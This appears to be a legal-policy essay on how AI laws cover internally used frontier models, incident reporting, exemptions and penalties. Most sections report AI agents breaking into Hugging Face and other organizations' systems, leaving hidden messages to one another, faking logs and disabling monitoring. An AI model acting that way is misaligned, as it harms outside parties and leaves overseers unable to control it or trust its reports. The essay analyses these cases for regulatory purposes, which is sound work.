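Work done by AI models now makes up a large part of what AI companies do. Infobae (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, October 2026) reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is less reliable than the code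 figure because it depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Some of this work uses models that customers can also buy.

The version of a model used inside the company may behave quite differently from the one customers get. Kwon and Casper explain that developers often work internally with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Staff may also let an internal model read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. A customer's chatbot normally can't do any of these things, so a safety report on the public version could reveal little about the risks of the internal one.

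A model used only by a company's employees can still harm people outside the company, so internal use alone may not justify an exemption. Similarly, Ralston Purina's stock offer was not legally private just because the company made it only to employees.

### What each law requires before release

The table shows which duties apply to a model that never leaves its developer.

| Law or proposal | Duties before any release | What begins only with release |
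|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports; for large developers, a framework covering internal risks and confidential summaries | Transparency report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, plus a disclosure statement identifying each large developer | Transparency report |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Disputed; if the model is covered, a safety framework and incident reports | Detailed report on the model |
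| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill | Taking part in federal evaluations and handing over materials on request | Ban on models whose developers have not complied |
| FRONTIER Act, a US House bill | Incident reports; possible restrictions if a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Transparency report |
| White House testing framework | None | Voluntary testing shortly before release |

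California and New York regulate internal use more than their definitions of "deploy" suggest. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also explain how they review their risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

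The quarterly summaries that large developers send the state cover only the assessments of internal use they have made. Neither law sets a minimum for how often or how thoroughly companies must assess internal use. A company whose framework promises one assessment a year might have nothing to send in the other three quarters. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that this kind of reporting duty rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously.

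California and New York also differ on how a developer can change the three-month reporting schedule. In California, a developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. To stop a company from switching to annual reports, the state would have to object that the schedule was unreasonable. The New York State Senate text requires the regulator's agreement before a developer can make such a change.

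California conceded confidentiality late in drafting its law. According to California Assembly's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a committee analysis written that September, earlier drafts required developers to publish their internal risk assessments. The final law gives the state only summaries and exempts them from public records requests. It expressly lets officials share incident and whistleblower reports with the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but does not mention sharing the summaries. New York's regulator can share them with other government bodies.

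New York's confidentiality clause appears to contain a drafting error. It protects reports on internal use made under section 1421, but section 1422 is the one that requires them. A court would probably protect the reports anyway, because another clause requires the regulator to set up a confidential way to submit them. Correcting the section number would remove the doubt before the first reports arrive in 2027.

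Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the laws and bills they studied. The scope of the rules is unclear, the required assessments happen at fixed points while models keep changing, and regulators can't independently find out which internal models exist. In their example, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model's abilities may have changed substantially, but the company decides which changes are important enough to require a new disclosure. Even if a quarterly summary arrives on time, the state doesn't receive the test data behind it.

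### How much use is "extensive"?

Neither state defines "extensively". The word appears only in the requirement to explain how the company reviews risks before making a decision, so it has a narrower role than Kwon and Casper suggest when they call it the threshold for regulating internal use. A developer could interpret "extensively" narrowly enough to avoid its own review, but it would still have to cover internal risks in its framework and provide quarterly summaries.

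Several measures could give the word a fixed meaning. The table applies five of them to two invented cases and one real one. In the first, 3,000 engineers each use a coding assistant for an hour a day, 20 days a month. The assistant can only suggest changes. In the second, ten researchers run 500 copies of a research agent all month with normal safeguards, and the copies can start training runs. The real case is the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The thresholds are illustrative.

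| Possible test of "extensive" use | Coding assistant | Research agent | OpenAI's hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 employees use the model | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Its copies run for more than 10,000 hours in 30 days | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| It may change live systems, start training runs or alter monitoring | No | Yes | Not intentionally |
| It runs with reduced safeguards | No | No | Yes |
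| It leads more than 10% of the company's research | No | Possibly | No |

Counting employees is the worst test, because it covers the harmless assistant and misses both of the more worrying cases. Ten people can now supervise more automated work than hundreds could do themselves.

Running time is a better measure. The assistant totals 60,000 hours a month and the research agent 360,000. About 1,200 OpenAI agents found a shared message board during the July episode, and that many agents would together pass 10,000 hours of running time in under nine hours. But an hour on faster chips allows more work than an hour on slower ones. Kwon and Casper suggest counting the total compute a model uses in operation, which is easier to verify and harder to manipulate. They acknowledge that this may not track risk well, and in this example a low limit would treat the assistant the same as the research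 agent.

A rule based on a model's permissions would separate those two cases, since only the research agent can start training another model. It would not have covered OpenAI's test, because the company meant to keep its models off the internet, but a rule about reduced safeguards would have. A model's share of research is the least practical measure, because companies would have to define when a model "leads" a project and could change the result by changing the definition.

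The best rule would probably combine three of these measures. A company would review a model's risks before giving it any permission on a published list, before running it with reduced safeguards, and in any case once its computing use over a rolling 30-day period passed a limit. The rolling total would help with another problem that Kwon and Casper raise: staff may gradually come to rely on an experimental model without formally deciding to adopt it. Versions that started from the same weights would have to count together, or a company could stay below the limit by dividing work among them.

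The rule would need an adjustment for safety testing, because a company can't finish assessing a model's hacking ability before running the tests that measure it. Before those tests, the review should cover whether the test environment can contain the model and who will monitor it. As with the safe harbor for outside testers, New York could probably adopt this definition by rule, while California would need a new law unless companies wrote the definition into their own frameworks.

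### Whether an unreleased model is on the EU market

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. A system can fall under the Act even if the company never sells it, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use. But the provision on the Act's scope mentions general-purpose models only when a provider places them "on the market", and a company that keeps a model to itself does not appear to do that.

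Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that a model should count as being on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper argue that this covers most internal use, because staff rarely work with a bare model. A research agent, for example, also needs tools, permissions and connections to the company's computers, and together with the model these make a system.

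However, the same recital excepts a model used in purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, if the use doesn't affect people's rights. A model that summarizes the minutes of staff meetings would fit this exception. A model that writes most of the code for a company's products is much harder to describe as inessential to them. The answer is less clear for a model that only designs experiments for a successor model due in a year. Recitals guide courts but don't create binding rules by themselves, so the question will remain open until a court or the European Commission answers it.

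Even if the Act covers an internal model, the provider reveals less about it than about a released one. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show compliance, applies to risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But signatories must give the regulator a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when they place it on the market. Before then, the regulator mainly receives reports of serious incidents and a general description of the company's safety process. Providers also judge for themselves whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment.

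### A federal duty with a ban that begins at release

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require every developer of advanced AI for interstate or foreign commerce to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation program. On request, a developer would have to provide its code, training data and model weights, far more than any state can demand. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

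On paper, the duty would cover a company that used a very large model only to automate its own research. But the bill enforces the duty by barring noncompliant developers from deploying their systems, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that the ban would have no effect on a model used only inside the company. The department also couldn't request materials from a company it didn't know about, so a developer might break the law for years before anyone noticed.

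A penalty for failing to take part would solve the first problem. Solving the second requires companies to come forward, for example by notifying the department when they begin using a model internally above some level of compute. The department could then decide whether to ask for more information.

### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. One of the models was public and another was unreleased. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off, but had not told them to attack another company.

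Of the three state laws, only California's was in force. If at least one of the models exceeded the compute threshold, OpenAI had to report any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: someone gains access to the weights and a person dies or is injured, a loss of control kills or injures someone, or a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The break-in fit none of these three. The committee analysis of SB 53 shows that the bill's drafters limited some categories to actual harm to meet opponents' concerns.

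The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to produce it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena examined each condition in July and found it far from clear that OpenAI had a duty to report. The models had bypassed restrictions, but nobody outside the company yet knew whether they had tried to hide it.

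The exclusion in California's AI law applies only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the statute expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation measured hacking. Arnold and Llerena therefore thought the break-in arguably fell outside the exclusion. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to establish, since the attack had caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

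The state decided that OpenAI did not have to report the incident. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at an August 10 hearing that it had not met SB 53's threshold, and that the state had learned of the recent AI break-ins through voluntary public disclosure (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

Later that month, the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that added more evidence. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs are much better evidence of deception than anything that was public in July. The case for catastrophic risk also seems stronger than the state's answer suggests. SB 53's definition includes autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade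 their developer's control. Both had happened, though on a far smaller scale than the law's threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties. The Office of Emergency Services nevertheless told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition of an incident, so the same questions would arise about a similar break-in once they take effect. New York's reporting period would start sooner, because its 72 hours run from when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. If an investigator finds faked logs six weeks after a break-in, the developer could argue that it only discovered the deception then.

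California's quarterly summaries don't fill the gap. OpenAI would have to summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law doesn't specify whether testing a model counts as using it. When the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything, Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic. He said the office "can receive" the summaries, which doesn't establish that any had arrived.

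The EU's Code of Practice is a stronger basis for requiring a report. Signatories must report serious incidents throughout a model's life. Kwon and Casper include serious cybersecurity breaches among these incidents, even for a model that never reaches the market. The dispute over unreleased models might not matter much here, because one of the models involved was already public. If OpenAI also offered that model in Europe, the Act covered it without the need for Recital 97.

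Ordinary data-breach laws wouldn't have required OpenAI to explain what its models did, because they place the duty on the company that loses people's personal data. Here, that would have been the victim, not OpenAI, so states had to ask OpenAI for more information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that did so.

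### Incidents that stay out of sight

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look through about 141,000 of its own test logs, where it found three cases in which Claude had entered the systems of real organizations after an outside evaluator left an internet connection open. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 only encourages companies to report incidents with non-frontier models, so it would not have required Anthropic to report that case even if someone had been hurt.

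Voluntary disclosure can also be slow or incomplete. Mission Local cited a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a May incident in which agents took over a German website. OpenAI had not previously disclosed the incident. METR and Redwood had access to only 18 days of the later episode, from June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving them access, but it also chose which questions they could answer.

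Another episode comes closer to the fourth category in SB 53. According to Associated Press' account of California's lawsuit, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this happened during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. A regulator would still have to prove that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the episode demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

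### What should trigger a report

In August, with only days left in the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had declined to support before the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it would define as conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise that company's confidential information.

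This definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in without requiring proof of deception or catastrophic risk. But it protects only third parties, so it would not cover a model that disabled its developer's own monitoring, though OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around internal security. Because monitoring alone would not inform the state, an amendment would need to require both monitoring and reporting to the state.

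Arnold and Llerena propose a broader trigger, covering events that would change what the government or the public knows about the risks. These could include unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of a company's security. The trigger would cover both the break-in and the disabled monitoring. But a company can't easily predict what a regulator will find informative, much as an issuer once had to guess what a court would think of its buyers.

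A short list of reportable events would give companies more certainty about what to report. It could include a model entering an outside system without permission, leaving its test environment, or disabling or falsifying its developer's monitoring. Reporting would not require proof of harm or of the model's intentions. The regulator could keep Arnold and Llerena's broader test for events that nobody foresaw, and add those events to the list once it understood them.

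The reports would also have to include more detail. California's form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena want reports to state how quickly the company detected the event, whether it had seen earlier warnings, how far the model's safeguards differed from the public version's, and what must happen before testing resumes. A company could send a brief notice first and add those details after it had contained the problem.

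### Developers' objections

Reports on internal models could reveal trade secrets, such as how a company trains them or what its next product can do. xAI made a related argument when it challenged California's training-data law, saying that its datasets were valuable because they were not public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The objection is weaker for SB 53's summaries because they are confidential, whereas the training-data law requires publication.

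Kwon and Casper accept that confidential information can leak, but point to industries that already share secrets with regulators. Nuclear inspectors work inside power plants, and drug companies give the Food and Drug Administration detailed plans before they test a drug on people. These regulators have secure facilities and staff who understand what they receive. A state emergency office would need both before it asked AI developers for detailed test results.

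Companies also worry about slowing safety research. Researchers sometimes have to remove a model's safeguards to learn what it can do, and they might run fewer of these tests if each one brought paperwork or bad publicity. OpenAI said that tighter security for training and evaluation had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But those problems came from building better safeguards, and describing an incident afterwards takes much less time and money. Arnold and Llerena suggest regular reports that combine several minor events and don't identify the company, so that developers aren't punished for finding problems.

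Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposal would burden smaller rivals and could protect OpenAI's lead. This is a good reason to require expensive monitoring only from large developers, but a weaker reason to excuse small developers from filing a one-page notice after their model has broken into someone else's computers.

Finally, a government file on unreleased models could attract thieves. An internal model may be more capable than anything on sale, and Kwon and Casper expect foreign governments to target such models. A thief could use a summary of a model's general abilities and permissions to choose which company to attack, but the summary wouldn't contain the model itself. Handing over the weights, as the Senate bill would require on request, is riskier because it creates another copy to steal. A regulator could reduce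 that risk by testing the model on the developer's own computers and keeping only the results. Companies should also be able to withhold the details of a security flaw until they have fixed it, as long as they report at once that the flaw exists.

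## Detecting and punishing misuse of AI exemptions

Developers report incidents to the state only if they accept that the law covers them. A company that undercounts its compute, or wrongly considers itself too small to be covered, reports nothing, and the state has no routine way of noticing. The SEC has a similar problem with issuers that skip Form D, but those issuers are supposed to file when they use an exemption, whereas most AI laws require nothing of a company that thinks it isn't covered.

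### Who has to identify itself

| Law | Who must identify itself | Public list | Notice from a company that considers itself outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027, renewed every two years | Yes | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers, from January 2027, renewed every year | Yes | None |
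| FRONTIER Act bill | Large frontier developers, from a year after enactment, renewed every year | Yes | None |
| EU AI Act | Providers whose models reach the systemic-risk threshold | Yes, of models | Only from a provider contesting that its model poses systemic risk |

The disclosure statement in the New York State Senate text names the developer, its offices, its contact people and its main owners. It doesn't include revenue, compute or a list of models, so readers can't tell from it whether a company has classified itself correctly. The public list of filers is more useful, because anyone can see who is missing. Companies on the list also have a reason to check it, because they share the regulator's costs and each pays more when a large developer fails to file.

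A private developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it in the statement, but once it goes public it only has to name owners of 50% or more. If a cloud company owned 40% of a developer, which might make the two companies affiliates, the developer would no longer have to name it after going public. The regulator could still look for the stake in SEC filings, since most holders of more than 5% of a listed company must report their stakes there.

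California's officials could compile their own list from the safety frameworks that large developers publish, but it would include only companies that had complied.

### Asking a company whether it is covered

Suppose a company with $700 million in revenue releases a model that performs about as well as models known to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. The company isn't on New York's list, so the state's new AI office asks for its training records to find out how much compute it used. The company replies that the office has authority only over frontier developers and that it isn't one, and the office can't prove otherwise without the records.

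In *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943) and *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court let federal labor officials enforce subpoenas without first proving that the companies were covered by the laws in question. State courts often take a similar approach. The RAISE Act doesn't itself give the office subpoena power, but New York's attorney general has general powers to investigate businesses.

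Someone still has to suspect a company before a regulator will subpoena it. A model's good performance is weak evidence that it was trained with a lot of compute, because a distilled model can perform well with little training. President Biden's 2023 executive order avoided part of this problem by requiring reports from anyone with a very large computing cluster, whatever they used it for, as well as from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

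Even a company that is clearly covered can be slow to provide information. At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In a complaint filed in November, Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with his office.

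A state suing over a missing report will normally have to prove how much compute the company used, but Columbia relies on a true exemption, so it would probably have to prove that it was doing academic research. Legislators could reduce this difference in the burden of proof by adopting a presumption, as the EU has. For example, a company that spent more than $50 million on computing for one model could count as a frontier developer unless its records showed that it used fewer than 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, $50 million buys about 9×10^25 operations.

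### Auditors and verifiers

Illinois's annual audits, which begin in 2028, will check companies that already accept that they are large developers. The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly limits the audits to the section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal use, although Levi and colleagues describe them as covering the law's obligations in general. Incident reporting is in another section, so an auditor who found an unreported incident might not have to mention it unless the company had also broken its own framework.

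The auditor can see whatever the audit reasonably requires, but the company may redact the report before sending it to the state. Nobody licenses or inspects the auditors. After Enron collapsed, Congress addressed the same weakness in financial auditing by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

The US House of Representatives bill would require a similar audit of large developers. Its licensed verification organizations would be a stronger check, but they would assess only the very large developers. They would have to report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. An organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The department would revoke an organization's license if models it had verified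 turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organization had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

The bill would also make verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, because a single disaster could bankrupt them. But with immunity this broad, the threat of losing their license would be verifiers' main incentive to be careful, and the department might hesitate to revoke a license if only two or three firms could do the job.

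Six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by December 31. Those auditors will examine only companies that volunteered, so they won't find companies that are evading the rules. A cheaper check would be for a company's financial auditor, who already verifies its revenue, to confirm its spending on training compute too.

### Employees who know the numbers

Employees may be the only people who know that their company has undercounted. Illinois forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. California has similar protections.

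In both states, covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That definition suits reports about dangerous models, but an engineer running the training cluster is more likely to know the compute total, and an accountant would know the revenue. They would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws. Employees in New York would also have to rely on general whistleblower law, because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The federal bill doesn't have one either.

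A second gap is that the special protections bind frontier developers, so someone who reports that an employer is secretly above the threshold gets them only if the report turns out to be right. Extending the protections to anyone who reasonably believes that the employer is a frontier developer would solve this.

The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. None of the AI laws offers a reward. Copying the SEC's program wouldn't help much under the present caps, because the penalty for a first violation in any of the three states is at most $1 million, just below the program's threshold.

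### What a violation costs

The table compares the maximum penalties with the annual revenue of a company at the states' $500 million threshold.

| Law and violation | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois: no disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | 0.07% for a full year |
| California: other violations by large developers | $1 million per violation | 0.2% |
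| New York and Illinois: other violations by large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 0.2%, then 0.6% |
| FRONTIER Act bill: no disclosure statement | $10,000 a day | 0.7% for a full year |
| FRONTIER Act bill: most other reporting violations | $1 million per violation per day | 6% for 30 days |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | The higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover | At least 3% |

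New York's penalty of $1,000 a day is too small to deter a company from staying hidden. The attorney general might be able to add the $1 million penalty by arguing that a disclosure statement is a document the law requires the company to transmit. Even that is less than 2% of the roughly $56 million it costs to rent enough computing power for 10^26 operations. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million penalty is about 80 minutes of revenue.

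Rescission in securities law returns investors' money, so the amount owed grows with the size of the deal. Telegram repaid $1.2 billion, about 65 times its penalty. The state AI laws have no comparable remedy, and their penalty caps are the same for a company that saved $100,000 by skipping a report as for one that earned $1 billion from the model. A fairer maximum would be the larger of a fixed sum and a share of the model's training cost or revenue, with low penalties for paperwork errors.

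Fines under the EU's AI Act increase with the size of the company. The Commission can also impose them for withholding information or giving misleading answers, which makes it riskier for a company to deny that the Act covers it. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models only from August 2026, and it doesn't appear to have done so yet.

### Lawsuits under older laws

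On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI under two laws that long predate frontier AI, California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

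The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, as well as restitution, the surrender of profits and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted a violation for every person who saw a misleading safety promise. The surrender of profits resembles rescission more closely than anything in SB 53 does, because the amount depends on what the company gained.

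These older laws have no compute or revenue threshold, so a company can't defend itself by claiming to be too small. They are also much less predictable than SB 53. A developer can look up whether SB 53 requires it to publish a transparency report, but nobody knows how much monitoring a court will require to keep the testing of an AI agent from being a legal nuisance.

Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and an AI model's false report to Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

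New York and Illinois rule out private suits under their AI laws, and in California only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties. Private plaintiffs therefore have to use general laws, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires them to have lost money or property because of the conduct. Many people worried about a future catastrophe will struggle to show such a loss, though a business whose servers were damaged by an AI agent probably could.

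### An industry regulator like FINRA

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a different kind of enforcer, an independent body that would vet AI models and report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just proposed a similar body with a board of technical experts and industry funding, and the leaders of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised his idea. It was unclear who would pay for the administration's version or what tests it would require.

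FINRA, the model for both plans, is a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public must join and pay fees. FINRA inspects its members, licenses their staff, and can fine or expel them. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

FINRA's worst failures occurred at the edges of its authority. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua, partly through a FINRA member firm. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that staff had received credible warnings years earlier but hadn't pursued them fully, in part because they doubted that the certificates were securities. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was also a member, but he ran his fraud through advisory accounts, and FINRA regulates brokers, not advisers. The SEC, which had wider powers, also missed both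 frauds for years.

A self-regulatory body for AI could pay more than the government and hire people who understand the models. It could also give companies more predictable rules than the improvised government interventions they have complained about. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argues that such a body can play only a narrow role and can't replace public oversight. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, argues that its effectiveness would depend on how the government designs it.

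The small number of members is a serious difficulty. No single broker dominates FINRA's budget, but with five to ten frontier developers, one company might pay a quarter of an AI regulator's costs. The law could reduce that company's influence by fixing fees in advance and keeping company executives off the board. Membership would also have to be compulsory, and a government agency would have to decide who must join. Otherwise, a company could avoid the regulator by declaring itself outside the regulator's scope.

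A private AI regulator would also need government review before expelling a developer from the market. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution probably doesn't let a private body make that decision alone. An AI regulator with that power would probably face the same challenge.

### Secret rules and federal preemption

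Nobody outside the government can police the White House's exemption for open-weight models while the testing framework is secret. Stan (2026) reported in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that officials finished the framework on August 1 and previewed it to selected companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish it.

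The federal bill would ban new state requirements for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The ban would cover developers of any size, so those below the bill's own thresholds would be exempt from these state requirements as well as the federal ones. If a company trained a dangerous model with 6×10^25 operations, federal law would impose none of these duties on it and the states couldn't impose their own.

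The timing also leaves a gap, because the ban on state rules has no delayed start, while the federal duties on frameworks, audits and registration would begin a year after enactment. California could argue that SB 53 still applies because it isn't "new", though the sponsors intend the ban to displace it. Congress could avoid the dispute by letting state duties continue until the matching federal ones begin.

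The bill would leave states more power than did the 1996 law that ended their review of Rule 506 offerings. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue for federal penalties. States could also keep enforcing general laws that don't target AI developers, so a case like California's against OpenAI would probably survive. It is less clear whether states' AI whistleblower rules would survive, because they govern how developers treat employees rather than what developers disclose.

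### A model clause for academic research

Experience with securities regulation suggests several conditions that a legislature could combine in one exemption. Academic research is a good place to try them, because few universities would need the exemption and a regulator could examine every claim. The draft below doesn't come from any bill.

1. **Scope.** A university need not publish a safety framework or transparency report for a frontier model that it trains and uses only for research whose methods and results it is free to publish. It must still report incidents and avoid false statements.
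2. **Notice.** Before training begins, the university tells the regulator who is sponsoring the work, how much compute it expects to use, which model it is starting from and who will hold the weights.
3. **Burden of proof.** The university must prove that it meets these conditions, and must send the regulator its supporting records within 30 days of a request.
4. **Anti-avoidance.** If a main purpose of an arrangement is to give someone else a frontier model without the usual duties, nobody who knew of that purpose may rely on the exemption. The regulator may treat the person receiving the model as its developer.
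5. **Expiry.** The exemption ends if the weights reach anyone whom the notice doesn't name, if anyone uses the model in a business, even internally, or if the model reaches a dangerous level of capability that the regulator has published. The university tests for this when training ends and after every major change. Whoever controls the model when the exemption ends takes on a developer's full duties and may not release it for 30 days.
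6. **Small errors.** The university keeps the exemption after a minor mistake made in good faith if it corrects the mistake within 30 days of discovering it. Transferring weights without permission, using the model in a business and skipping a required test never count as minor.

The capability level could match the ceiling proposed for open-weight models, with the same adversarial testing for any model near it. The regulator would again need to go to court to block a release for more than 30 days.

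### Three attempts to get around it

In the first attempt, a company gives a campus laboratory $67 million worth of computing. The laboratory trains a model with 1.2×10^26 operations, publishes its findings and licenses the weights to the company, which uses them to write its own software. The transfer doesn't end the exemption, because the notice names the company as a sponsor and holder of the weights. The company's first business use does end it, and the company then has a developer's duties. The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone planned this, and it knew about the company before training began.

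The second attempt uses distillation. The laboratory keeps its weights but publishes 50 million of the model's answers as a research dataset. A company downloads them and trains a small model with 8×10^24 operations. Nobody outside the university has used the original model. The anti-avoidance condition applies if emails show that the laboratory and the company planned the dataset together, but not if the company found it online. Treating every large dataset as a transfer would close this gap but also burden much ordinary research. It would be better to let the regulator test powerful small models directly, whatever their origin.

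In the third attempt, the university never files a notice, so it was never exempt and owes the same penalties as any other large developer. But the regulator has to find out that the model exists. A campus supercomputer would currently take years to train a frontier model, so the university would have to rent or borrow most of the chips. The law could require suppliers to see a receipt for the notice before giving a university more than 10^25 operations for one project, which is about 2.8 million chip-hours. A supplier can count those hours without inspecting the model. The university could still stay below each supplier's limit by dividing the run among eleven suppliers, but this would probably slow the training and would create eleven sets of invoices that an investigator could find.
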